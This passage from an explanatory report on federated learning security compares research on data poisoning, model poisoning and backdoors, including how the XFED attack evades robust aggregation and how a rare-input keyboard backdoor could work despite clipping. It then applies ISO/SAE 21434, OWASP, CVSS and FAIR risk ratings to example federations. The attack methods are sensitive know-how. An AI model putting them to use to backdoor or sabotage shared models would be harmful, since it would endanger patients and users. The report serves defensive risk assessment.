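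They rule out the other six because the combinations make little sense. For example, a data poisoner who can't see the model has nothing to adapt to, and an attacker who has broken into a device would attack the model updates rather than the data, because that attack is stronger.

In Federation B, the two limits correspond to 1,000 and 100 phones. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop, not from measurements of real attackers. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they knew how production systems work but also had a stake in the answer. The cost argument is strongest against very large attacks. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, 100 phones would cost only $2,500, not counting the work of breaking into them.

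The experiments used three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and Purchase (shopping records). All the attacks were untargeted. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies under plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
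| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, with a loss of about 2 points from model poisoning and about 5 from data poisoning. The difference matters because few operators would call a model robust if 0.01% of clients could cause a ten-point loss.

Simple defences did much better. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, losses were below one point at the realistic limits, and in most settings they stayed below one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while norm clipping lost less than five points. Capping the number of examples each client may contribute alone stopped most data poisoning. Norm clipping takes far less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares every pair of updates.

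### Why the results for plain averaging don't transfer to Federation B

Shejwalkar's group says plain averaging is robust because the coordinator samples clients, so many rounds include no compromised client. This explanation holds in their simulation, but it depends on how many clients the coordinator samples and how the group measured the damage.

Under plain averaging, the paper's model poisoner multiplies an update by an enormous number, such as $10^{20}$. According to the paper, selecting the poisoner once prevents any further learning. But the paper measures damage by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so if the attack ruins the model in round 300, the recorded accuracy may come from round 299. The experiment therefore partly measured how much the model had learned before the first poisoned round.

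The usual FEMNIST setup had 34,000 clients, and the coordinator sampled 50 of them in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, there are about three. The coordinator would take 227 rounds on average to select one of them, and in 11% of training runs it would never select any.

Federation B would fare worse. With the same share of malicious clients, it has 100 compromised phones and samples 1,000 phones per round, so it would first select a compromised phone after about 11 rounds on average. Under plain averaging, the model would have learned very little by then. Shejwalkar's group found that sampling more clients strengthens this attack but makes no noticeable difference to the other attacks.

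An update multiplied by $10^{20}$ is also easy to detect, and any sensible limit on an update's norm would neutralise it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that norm clipping works against untargeted attacks by a tiny share of clients, and they give little reason to think a federation of phones can do without it.

### What the argument says about hospitals

For federations of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues make two claims that rest on different kinds of evidence.

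In one simulation of data poisoning, 50 organisations collected data from many users, a small percentage of whom supplied false data. The attack had no effect, even under plain averaging. Honest users outweighed the false data when it was spread across all the organisations, and honest organisations outweighed it when it was concentrated in a few.

They did not test model poisoning in this setting because they consider it impractical. The attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and stay there throughout training. They argue that large data breaches don't show this is feasible, because the thieves only copy information and soon leave. A participant that attacked its partners would be breaching a contract and possibly committing a crime.

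These are good reasons to expect few attacks, but they concern only the first factor in the likelihood formula. In Federation A, all ten hospitals take part in every round, so an intruder who gets into one of them is certain to be included. The intruder would also control a tenth of the average, compared with a fiftieth for one organisation in the simulation. A labelling contractor that worked for four hospitals could influence 40% of the average, far more than the few poisoned organisations in the test could.

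The chance of an intrusion also rises with the number of hospitals. Suppose each hospital has a 2% chance per year that an intruder takes over its training machine, independently of the others. The chance that an intruder takes over at least one of the ten machines in a year is then $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. Most such intruders would probably have no interest in the model. An assessor for Federation A should spend more effort on whether intruders would be interested in the model, and on the hospitals' security, than on sampling.

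### TFLlib and the gap between research and practice

Shejwalkar's experiments left out backdoors. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests backdoors with TFLlib, a software library its authors wrote to run attacks under more realistic conditions. The paper identifies three gaps between research and practice.

One gap is in the threat models, which often assume that malicious clients join every round, make up 20% to 50% of the federation, or can see honest clients' updates. Another is in the experimental setup, where all clients tend to have similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections, and many papers test only simple image models. The last is in the measurements, because a success rate from the final round may not show that an attack works only occasionally or ruins the model for ordinary use.

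TFLlib instead averages a backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training and records how much it fluctuates. The experiments covered images, text and tabular data. Of the 100 clients, ten took part in each round and between 1% and 10% were malicious. The coordinator used plain averaging with no defence.

Under ideal conditions, several backdoors worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On Texas100, the hospital discharge records, the EdgeCase attack, which targets unusual inputs, stayed effective, but three others succeeded much less often. On Purchase100, a version of the shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients worked well at one proportion of malicious clients, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that same proportion. Several attacks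 still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Adding more malicious clients didn't always help the attacker.

Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors remain a real threat but that research has overstated how reliably they work. They attribute the weaker results partly to random selection. However, the paper's ideal and practical settings differ in how much the clients' data, devices and connections vary, so comparing them can't show how much protection random selection gives by itself.

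TFLlib's test is also much smaller than a phone fleet. One malicious client in 100 is ten times the share that Shejwalkar's group allows a data poisoner, and 100 times the share for a model poisoner. When the coordinator selects that client, it is one of ten participants, like a hospital in Federation A. TFLlib's results may therefore apply better to a large group of organisations that take turns participating than to a million phones.

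Chen's group also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. Only IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower list a robust aggregation rule. The other 11 list no protection against poisoning, although most offer some privacy protection.

This means an assessor can't assume that the software came with a defence, and should ask to see the aggregation code and its settings. The survey doesn't show that most deployed federations are undefended, however. Six of the 14 platforms are listed only as simulators, and an operator can add a clipping rule to a platform that doesn't advertise one. The survey also omits NVIDIA FLARE and Vantage6.

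### Checking two of TFLlib's calculations

Chen and colleagues support their argument about threat models with two calculations for a federation of 100 clients that samples ten per round. The arithmetic is roughly correct in both, but each result applies more narrowly than it seems to.

In the first, the coordinator picks ten different clients out of 100 for each round. An attacker who wants a 99% chance of having at least four malicious clients in a round needs to compromise 69 of the 100. The number would be 71 if the coordinator could pick the same client twice.

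The larger problem is the assumption that an attacker needs four malicious clients in every round. Some attacks need only one, and an attacker can wait for a favourable round. With ten malicious clients in the federation, at least one takes part in 67% of rounds. Four or more take part in only 0.8% of rounds, but that is still about 16 rounds in a training run of 2,000.

The second calculation concerns an attack that lasts for five successive rounds. Each client has a 10% chance of selection, so the probability is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, which the paper calls "almost impossible". This is the probability that the coordinator selects one named client in five particular rounds. An attacker with ten clients doesn't mind which of them takes part:

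$$\left(1 - \frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}\right)^5 \approx 0.67^5 \approx 13\%$$

The attacker can use any five successive rounds. With ten malicious clients, it would complete its first run of five after an average of about 20 rounds.

The paper's conclusion holds up better in a large fleet. With 100 compromised phones in Federation B, the chance that each of five given rounds includes at least one of them is about 1 in 130,000. With 1,000 phones, it is about 10%. But an attack that can use scattered rounds doesn't depend on such runs.

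### Rare inputs and the missing majority

The best argument on the other side starts from backdoor attacks, which *Back to the Drawing Board* left out. A backdoor on a rare input has to overcome only the honest clients that have similar examples, whereas untargeted poisoning has to overcome honest clients on every kind of input. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, but fails as an untargeted attack even when there are no defences.

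Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 phones in Federation B, or 0.1% of the fleet, and wants the keyboard to complete an unusual phrase in a particular way. If only one honest user in 10,000 types the phrase, about 100 honest phones have data on it, and the attacker's phones outnumber them ten to one.

Clipping still limits how far each selected phone can move the model, so the attack's speed depends on which of the two numbers of phones that *Back to the Drawing Board* considers realistic, 100 or 1,000, the attacker controls. In the earlier example of a white square on an X-ray, the attacker had to move a single parameter by 0.4, with a clipping limit of 1. If the keyboard backdoor needed the same distance, the attacker's phones would have to be selected 400 times, at 0.001 per selection. That would take about 400 rounds with 1,000 phones, while 100 phones would cover only a quarter of the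 distance in 1,000 rounds. Real networks may need a much larger or smaller change, and honest updates may undo some of the attacker's progress, so the example shows only that 0.1% of phones isn't obviously too few.

Existing experiments suggest the same conclusion but don't prove it. EdgeCase was the attack that remained effective on hospital records in TFLlib. In earlier tests of norm clipping on Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked more than half the time. But in the *RoFL* experiments, slow backdoors on rare inputs needed a client that joined every round, which is easy for a hospital and very hard for a phone.

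### Attacks that need no coordination

Attack researchers have also responded to criticism that their assumptions are unrealistic. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which attacks models that clients adapt while using them, restricts the attacker to its normal rounds and gives it no access to honest clients' data or updates. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) uses only correctly labelled data. Its malicious client trains mostly on examples that are difficult for the model, so that its updates look like honest progress while the shared model gets worse at other inputs. Comparing the labels with the images would reveal nothing wrong, although checking the training program might reveal the altered selection of examples.

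*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require compromised clients to communicate. In most earlier attacks that evade robust aggregation, the malicious clients share information and agree on an update. On a large scale, this requires a control server, which is expensive to run and which defenders could detect.

An XFED client works alone. It first trains honestly to get a model $w^k$, then moves all of its parameters towards zero:

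$$\tilde{w}^k = w^k - \mu\,\frac{w^k}{\lVert w^k \rVert_2}$$

The distance $\mu$ has to be large enough to do damage but small enough to look normal. Each infected client estimates it from how much the shared model changed between past rounds. Infected clients all use the same method, so they push the model in a similar direction without communicating.

One test used 10,000 clients, 20% of them malicious. The model was trained on shopping records and normally reached about 75% accuracy. XFED cut this by 40 percentage points under Multi-Krum and by 71 under *FLAME*, which combines clustering, clipping and noise. It cut accuracy by only 3 points under FLTrust, in which the coordinator keeps a small trusted dataset and favours updates that agree with it. On handwritten digits, Mouri's group reports that 5% of clients were enough to break five of the defences.

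Mouri and colleagues say they disagree with Shejwalkar's group about whether plain averaging is enough to protect real federations. Their results show that several well-known defences fail against a large attack, but not that such an attack is likely. Twenty percent of Federation B is 200,000 phones. They suggest that malware could spread through flaws in apps or compromised software updates, and cite real malware that infected devices on a large scale, but the phone keyboard attack they describe is hypothetical. Removing the control server makes a large group of infected phones easier to run, but the attacker still has to infect them.

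XFED also works better against hospitals than phones. It needs a series of past models to estimate $\mu$, and a phone in Federation B joins one round on average, so it may see only one model. The intruder at the tenth hospital receives all 1,000 models and controls a tenth of the federation. FLTrust, the defence that worked best, is also awkward to use with the hospitals because the company that hosts the coordinator has no X-rays for a trusted dataset. Any X-rays it bought would have to be well balanced. In one of Mouri's tests, accuracy under FLTrust fell from 74% to 62% when the trusted dataset contained too many examples of one class.

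### What both sides could agree on

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of a realistic attacker. The table converts each study's figure into phones in Federation B.

| Study | Share of malicious clients | Phones in Federation B | Average number per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, model poisoning | Up to 0.01% | 100 | 0.1 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, data poisoning | Up to 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
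| Chen and colleagues | 1% to 10% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10 to 100 |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 10% | 100,000 | 100 |
| Mouri and colleagues, main tests | 20% | 200,000 | 200 |

The largest number of phones is 2,000 times the smallest, so a defence can pass Shejwalkar's tests and fail Mouri's without either result being wrong.

Both sides could accept that a few hundred phones are unlikely to ruin a keyboard model for everyone if the coordinator clips updates. They could also agree that clipping adds little enough overhead to use in any case, and that its success against untargeted attacks is little evidence that it stops backdoors. Neither side has good evidence about how many phones a real attacker would control. An assessor who relies on any row of the table should explain why its number fits the federation and how the answer would change if that number were ten times higher.

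The dispute about percentages hardly matters for hospitals, because one compromised hospital is 10% of Federation A and the coordinator selects it every time. It is still uncertain whether an attacker would break in, stay and care about the model, and none of these experiments measures that.

For phones, testing a backdoor on a rare input with 0.01% to 0.1% of a very large fleet compromised would be more informative than testing another attack with 20% compromised. The experiment would use random client selection and norm clipping, and track the backdoor's success rate throughout training. None of the studies in the table ran this test.

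## Turning likelihood and damage into a risk rating

Federation A's hospitals can't fix everything at once, so they must decide whether to address a possible backdoor or a possible leak of patient data first. A risk rating puts such different threats on one scale. Most methods combine a score for likelihood or feasibility with a score for damage.

### ISO/SAE 21434: points for effort

ISO and SAE began work on ISO/SAE 21434, the road-vehicle standard behind TARA, in 2016 and released it in August 2021, according to Abouelnaga and Jakobs. The standard suggests rating scales, but analysts may choose their own. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the suggested scales. The feasibility scale draws on ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The analyst assigns points for five kinds of effort, and more points mean a harder attack.

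| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult or none 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

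A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The analyst separately rates the damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy, then uses a matrix to look up the risk on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
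| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the standard of an attacker using Bluetooth to switch off a car's headlamps at night. The attack's feasibility is medium and its impact is severe, so the risk rating is 4. If several attack paths lead to the same damage, the analyst uses the most feasible one.

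The standard also allows two other ways to rate feasibility. One uses the attacker's distance from the target, with remote attacks rated most feasible. This method would be useless here, because every hospital and phone connects over a network and would get the top rating. The other uses part of CVSS, a scoring system for software flaws.

### OWASP: averages of 16 scores

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a risk rating method designed for applications. The tester scores 16 factors by picking one option for each. Unlike in ISO/SAE 21434, a higher score always means more risk.

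| Factor | Options and scores |
|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | None 1, some 3, advanced user 5, network and programming 6, security penetration 9 |
| Motive | Low or no reward 1, possible reward 4, high reward 9 |
| Opportunity | Needs full access or expensive resources 0, special access 4, some access 7, nothing 9 |
| Size of group | Developers or administrators 2, internal users 4, partners 5, authenticated users 6, anyone online 9 |
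| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible 1, difficult 3, easy 7, automated tools 9 |
| Ease of exploit | Theoretical 1, difficult 3, easy 5, automated tools 9 |
| Awareness of the weakness | Unknown 1, hidden 4, obvious 6, public 9 |
| Detection | Active detection 1, logged and reviewed 3, logged without review 8, not logged 9 |
| Loss of confidentiality | From 2 (a little non-sensitive data) to 9 (all data) |
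| Loss of integrity | From 1 (a little slightly corrupt data) to 9 (all data totally corrupt) |
| Loss of availability | From 1 (minimal interruption of secondary services) to 9 (all services lost) |
| Loss of accountability | Fully traceable 1, possibly traceable 7, anonymous 9 |
| Financial damage | Less than the cost of a fix 1, minor 3, significant 7, bankruptcy 9 |
| Reputation damage | Minimal 1, lost accounts 4, lost goodwill 5, brand damage 9 |
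| Non-compliance | Minor 2, clear 5, high-profile 7 |
| Privacy violation | One person 3, hundreds 5, thousands 7, millions 9 |

The likelihood is the average of the first eight scores. The technical impact is the average of the next four, and the business impact is the average of the last four. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high.

| Impact | Low likelihood | Medium | High |
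|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Note | Low | Medium |

OWASP tells testers to use the business impact when they have good information about it. In its worked example, doing so lowers the severity from high to low.

### CVSS: severity of a flaw, not risk

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) belongs to FIRST, an association of security-response teams. In version 4.0, an analyst starts with the eleven base metrics listed in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. Five describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: the attacker's location, the attack's complexity, any special conditions, the privileges required and whether a user must take part. The other six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in other systems affected through it.

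CVSS v4.0 produces a score from 0 to 10. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), its designers grouped about 15 million combinations of metrics into 270 sets and ranked the sets using expert comparisons. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* lists the upper bands as medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0).

A base score does not reflect who uses the software, for what purpose, or whether anyone is attacking it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity independent of any particular system. The security company Rapid7 (2023) warns against using them alone to assess risk. Adding threat and environmental metrics brings the score closer to a measure of risk, but someone who knows the deployment has to supply them.

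### Rating four threats

The scores below are illustrative. They are based on invented facts about the two federations, and another assessor could defend different scores. At the start, neither federation uses norm clipping or secure aggregation. Federation A runs one round an hour, and its coordinator compares the hospitals' updates using secret thresholds.

- **Hospital backdoor:** the intruder at the tenth hospital sends updates that make the model rank some collapsed lungs as routine.
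- **Keyboard sabotage:** compromised phones make Federation B's word suggestions useless.
- **Snooping coordinator:** an employee of the company that hosts Federation A searches individual updates for facts about patients.
- **Malicious file:** someone with a hospital's account sends Federation A's coordinator a model file that runs code when it opens.

| ISO/SAE 21434 | Hospital backdoor | Keyboard sabotage | Snooping coordinator | Malicious file |
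|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Feasibility | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Highest impact | Severe (safety) | Moderate (operation) | Major (privacy) | Severe (safety) |
| Risk | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The backdoor scores 7 for knowledge because the intruder has to learn the coordinator's secret thresholds to stay below them. The keyboard attack needs only one phone, since a single enormous update can ruin a plain average, but the attacker has to wait until the coordinator selects that phone. The employee already has the updates. The malicious file has a severe impact because whoever controls the coordinator can send any model to all ten hospitals.

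| OWASP | Hospital backdoor | Keyboard sabotage | Snooping coordinator | Malicious file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Motive | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Size of group | 5 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Ease of discovery | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Ease of exploit | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Awareness | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Detection | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| **Likelihood** | 5.5, medium | 5.875, medium | 6.0, high | 7.25, high |
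| Confidentiality | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Integrity | 3 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Availability | 1 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Accountability | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| **Technical impact** | 3.25, medium | 5.75, medium | 3.75, medium | 8.5, high |
| Financial | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Reputation | 9 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Non-compliance | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Privacy | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| **Business impact** | 6.5, high | 3.25, medium | 5.5, medium | 7.5, high |
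| **Severity** | High | Medium | High | Critical |

Ruining a keyboard model gets a higher technical impact score than hiding a backdoor in a medical model, because the scale mainly measures how much data is corrupt. The business impact scores correct this, but only by counting damage to the hospitals' finances and reputation, as none of the 16 factors covers injury. OWASP suggests that a military application might add a factor for loss of life, and Federation A should do the same.

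CVSS suits only the malicious file. Its base metrics are network access, low complexity, no special conditions, low privileges, no user action, and high losses on the coordinator, which give a score of 8.7 (high). If the analyst also counts high losses on the hospitals' machines, the score rises to 9.4 (critical). A test server that had never handled a model used on patients would get the same scores.

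The other three threats exploit how the federation is meant to work, so there is no software flaw to score. If an analyst used CVSS metrics to describe a backdoored update, the metrics could be identical whether the update came from a hospital with a tenth of the weight in the average or a phone with a thousandth.

### After norm clipping and secure aggregation

Suppose both federations first add norm clipping, then secure aggregation with length proofs, so that the coordinator can still enforce the clipping limit.

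| Threat | ISO risk: start | With clipping | With both | OWASP severity: start | With clipping | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital backdoor | 3 | 3 | **4** | High | High | **Critical** |
| Keyboard sabotage | 2 | 1 | 1 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Snooping coordinator | 4 | 4 | 1 | High | High | Medium |
| Malicious file | 5 | 5 | 5 | Critical | Critical | Critical |

Clipping makes keyboard sabotage much harder, because the attacker needs tens of thousands of phones instead of one. The ISO scores become 17 for time, 8 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 10 for window of opportunity and 4 for equipment. The total is 39, so feasibility is very low. In the OWASP rating, opportunity falls from 7 to 0 and ease of exploit from 5 to 3, but likelihood falls only to 4.75, which is still medium.

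Clipping hardly changes the hospital backdoor. In the *RoFL* experiments, one client that joined every round needed 75 rounds to get a backdoor working half the time. At one round an hour, that is about three days.

With secure aggregation, the employee would need the other parties' secret masks to read an update. The knowledge score rises to 11 and the window score to 10, which brings the total to 31 and the risk to 1. In the OWASP rating, the opportunity score falls to 0 and the ease of exploit score to 1, giving a likelihood of 4.625. These scores cover only individual updates. The employee might still learn something from the sum of the updates, so the sum needs its own rating.

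However, the control that protects patients' privacy also prevents the coordinator from comparing the hospitals' updates, which makes an attack on patients' safety easier. The intruder now has to work around only a length limit that every hospital knows, rather than secret thresholds, so the knowledge score falls from 7 to 3. The total falls to 17, feasibility rises to medium, and the risk rises from 3 to 4. In the OWASP rating, detection rises from 3 to 8, which raises the likelihood to 6.125 and the severity to critical.

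Neither control affects the malicious file. If the federation switched to a numbers-only format, an attacker would have to find an unknown flaw in a simple loader. That attack might score 17 for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 1 for window of opportunity and 0 for equipment, a total of 24, which would lower the risk from 5 to 3.

### Many clients, many rounds

The intruder could enter through any of the ten hospitals. Under the ISO rule, the analyst rates only the easiest one to enter, so the rating would be the same for one hospital as for ten. But in the earlier example, the yearly chance of an intrusion was 2% at one hospital and about 18% for at least one of the ten.

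Attacks that need several clients raise a different problem, which is how to combine the feasibility of their steps. EVITA, an earlier European research project on car security, rated a multi-step attack by the feasibility of its hardest step. Under that rule, infecting 10,000 phones is as feasible as infecting one, because every infection is equally hard. Unger and colleagues instead add up the points for the steps. Three infections worth 10 points each then total 30, which means very low feasibility even if one script can infect all three phones.

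Neither ISO/SAE 21434 nor OWASP has a field for the share of clients an attacker controls. EVITA came closest, because its window of opportunity depended on both the time needed and the number of targets, grouped as up to ten, up to 100, or more than 100. Because EVITA counts targets rather than measuring their share of the federation, taking over all ten clients in Federation A could score as little as 1 point, while taking over 101 phones, about 0.01% of Federation B, scores 10. An assessor can add the share as an extra factor, but also has to decide how many points a share such as 10% is worth.

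The number of rounds affects the ISO rating only through the time score, and the scale for that score has a large jump. Suppose Federation A, with both controls in place, ran one round a day instead of one an hour. The 75-round backdoor would take two and a half months. Its time score would rise from 4 to 17, raising its total from 17 to 30 and lowering its risk from 4 to 2. A longer stay gives the hospital more chances to notice the intruder, but the risk falls this much mainly because of the jump in the scale. EVITA's scale gave only 10 points for a period of up to six months, which would make the total 23 and the risk 3.

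### Arithmetic with labels

The numbers in these scales are ordinal, so they give the order of the levels but not the distance between them. An expert attacker scores 6 points and a proficient one scores 3, but that doesn't mean the expert is twice as skilled. Adding, averaging or multiplying these scores treats them as measurements.

OWASP starts from the formula "Risk = Likelihood * Impact", although its final step uses a matrix. Multiplying the initial scores gives $5.5 \times 6.5 = 35.75$ for the hospital backdoor and $6.0 \times 5.5 = 33$ for the snooping coordinator. OWASP lets testers change the scores attached to the options. If a tester lowered the top options for skill and reputation from 9 to 7, the options would stay in the same order, but the backdoor's product would fall to $5.25 \times 6.0 = 31.5$, below the snooping coordinator's.

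Averaging is also flawed because a high score on one factor can offset an obstacle on another, even though an attack usually needs every step to succeed. An attack that needs full access (scored 0) and is only theoretical (scored 1) would still have a high likelihood, 6.875, if the other six factors scored 9.

CVSS version 3, the previous one, did multiply. As Abouelnaga and Jakobs show, its exploitability score is

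$$E = 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U$$

where $V$ stands for the attacker's location, $C$ for the attack's complexity, $P$ for the privileges required and $U$ for user interaction. $P$ ranges from 0.27 to 0.85, so an attack that needs no privileges scores about three times as high as one that needs the most, other things being equal. NIST (2022) tested how well the version 3 equation captured the opinions of the experts who maintain it. Even a perfect match would show only that the formula reproduces their judgement, not that the judgement is right. Version 4.0 replaced the formula with the experts' ordering of the 270 sets.

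Similar choices affect impact. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give the impact formula as

$$I = 10(i_s + i_f) + i_o + i_p$$

for safety, finances, operation and privacy, with each scored 0, 1, 10 or 100. They attribute it to ISO/SAE 21434, although Abouelnaga and Jakobs and Marques and colleagues describe only separate ratings for the four categories. Under this formula, a major privacy breach scores 10, the same as a moderate injury. A hospital's data-protection officer might well object. Benyahya and colleagues propose adjustable weights, but someone still has to agree on them.

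### Why raters disagree

Two careful assessors can score the snooping coordinator differently. One gives 0 for knowledge because the employee already has the updates, which makes the total 10 and the risk 4. The other gives 7 because the updates are confidential, which makes the total 17 and the risk 3. The OWASP rating has the same ambiguity. If opportunity scores 0 because the attack requires full access, the severity falls from high to medium.

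The two methods also treat skill in opposite ways. OWASP rates how skilled the likely attackers are, so expert attackers raise the likelihood, while ISO rates how skilled an attacker has to be, so a need for experts lowers feasibility. OWASP's page opens with a disclaimer about the long debate over how to weight skill, and its maintainers no longer accept changes to that part. In the page's worked example, seven of the 16 scores match none of the published options.

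Marques and colleagues rated the headlamp attack again using scores from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, and got a risk of 3 instead of 4. The impact had dropped from the top level to the second, and their matrix would also have given 4 if the impact had stayed at the top. They attribute the difference to how their method calculates feasibility, but feasibility was in a middle band both times. CAPEC's severity describes a typical system, not a car that loses its headlamps at night. An assessor could make the same mistake with a triage model by taking a backdoor's severity from a catalogue.

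In *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022) call threat modelling repeatable if different experts arrive at the same list of threats. Benyahya and colleagues count six of TARA's seven steps as dependent on expert opinion, which makes such agreement hard to achieve. To address this, they propose an objectivity index, the average of four scores from 0 to 1 for the experts' certainty, peer review, use of measurable tools and impartiality.

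Suppose the hosting company rated the risk from its own employee and scored 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The index would be 0.35, a useful warning to the hospitals. But the experts score themselves, and if they raised their impartiality score from 0.1 to 0.9, the index would rise to 0.55.

Software can reduce the variation. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses language models to construct and rate attack paths. In four car projects, the tool found 11 paths that penetration tests confirmed. It still rates each threat by its most feasible path, so it would miss accumulation across hospitals, as a human analyst would.

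### Published scores and AIVSS

MELLODDY's confidentiality analysis is a published rating of a real federation, made on the analysis's own scales. Federated-learning software also has CVSS scores, such as the 9.8 and 8.8 for flaws in NVIDIA FLARE. Those scores rate coding mistakes, and fixing those mistakes wouldn't stop a hospital from sending a backdoored update.

OWASP is also developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents, which use tools and act with some independence. In March, Huang (2026) announced the current version in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines a published flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score with a score for agent risks, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing controls.

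This starting point suits the malicious file but not the other three threats, which have no published flaw to score. The agent score also fits poorly, because a coordinator that averages updates doesn't choose its own actions. Still, some of the risks OWASP includes in AIVSS also apply here, such as poisoned training data. OWASP also warns that privacy-preserving computation may conflict directly with the need to trace who did what, as secure aggregation does in Federation A.

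### The case for coarse ratings

According to OWASP, a rating of low, medium or high is usually precise enough for likelihood, and an agreed rating system saves time that people would otherwise spend arguing about priorities. The system also makes an organisation less likely to focus on minor, familiar risks while neglecting serious ones that it understands less well.

The evidence on federations supports using broad bands. Researchers assume that an attacker might control anywhere from 100 to 200,000 of Federation B's phones, so a likelihood given to one decimal place would be falsely precise. Broad bands can also prevent some arbitrary scoring choices from changing a rating. Changing the two top OWASP scores from 9 to 7 reversed which of two threats had the higher product, but both stayed in the high band.

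A one-point change can still move an attack into a different feasibility band. Keyboard sabotage scores 14 points, which makes its feasibility medium, but 13 points would make it high. An assessor can deal with this by recording the reason for each score and checking which changes to a single score would alter the final rating. For the hospital backdoor, the knowledge score needs the most careful checking, because lowering it from 7 to 3 would raise the risk rating.

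A coarse rating also can't show whether a control is worth its price. OWASP gives the example of a $100,000 control against fraud that costs $2,000 a year, which would take 50 years to pay for itself. The hospitals can't make this comparison if they know only that the backdoor risk is rated 4.

### What a quantitative estimate needs

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) expresses risk as money lost over time. The analyst estimates how often attackers will act, how likely they are to succeed and what a success would cost. In simplified form:

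$$\text{expected annual loss} = \text{attempts per year} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{loss per success}$$

Suppose there is an 18% chance each year that an intruder gets into at least one of the ten hospitals' training machines, one such intruder in 20 tries to poison the model, half of those attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected loss is about $45,000 a year. If only one intruder in 100 tries, it falls to $9,000, and if one in four tries, it rises to $225,000. FAIR analysts therefore usually enter ranges and simulate many possible years. They need records of intrusions, evidence about what intruders want, test results for the attack, and the cost of compensation, repairs and delayed treatment.

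Attack trees show where such probabilities come from. Unger and colleagues trace them to Weiss's "threat logic trees" of 1991. The attacker's goal is at the top, and each branch breaks it into smaller steps. At an AND node the attacker needs every step, and at an OR node any one is enough. If the steps are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND node. At an OR node, the probability that at least one branch succeeds is

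$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

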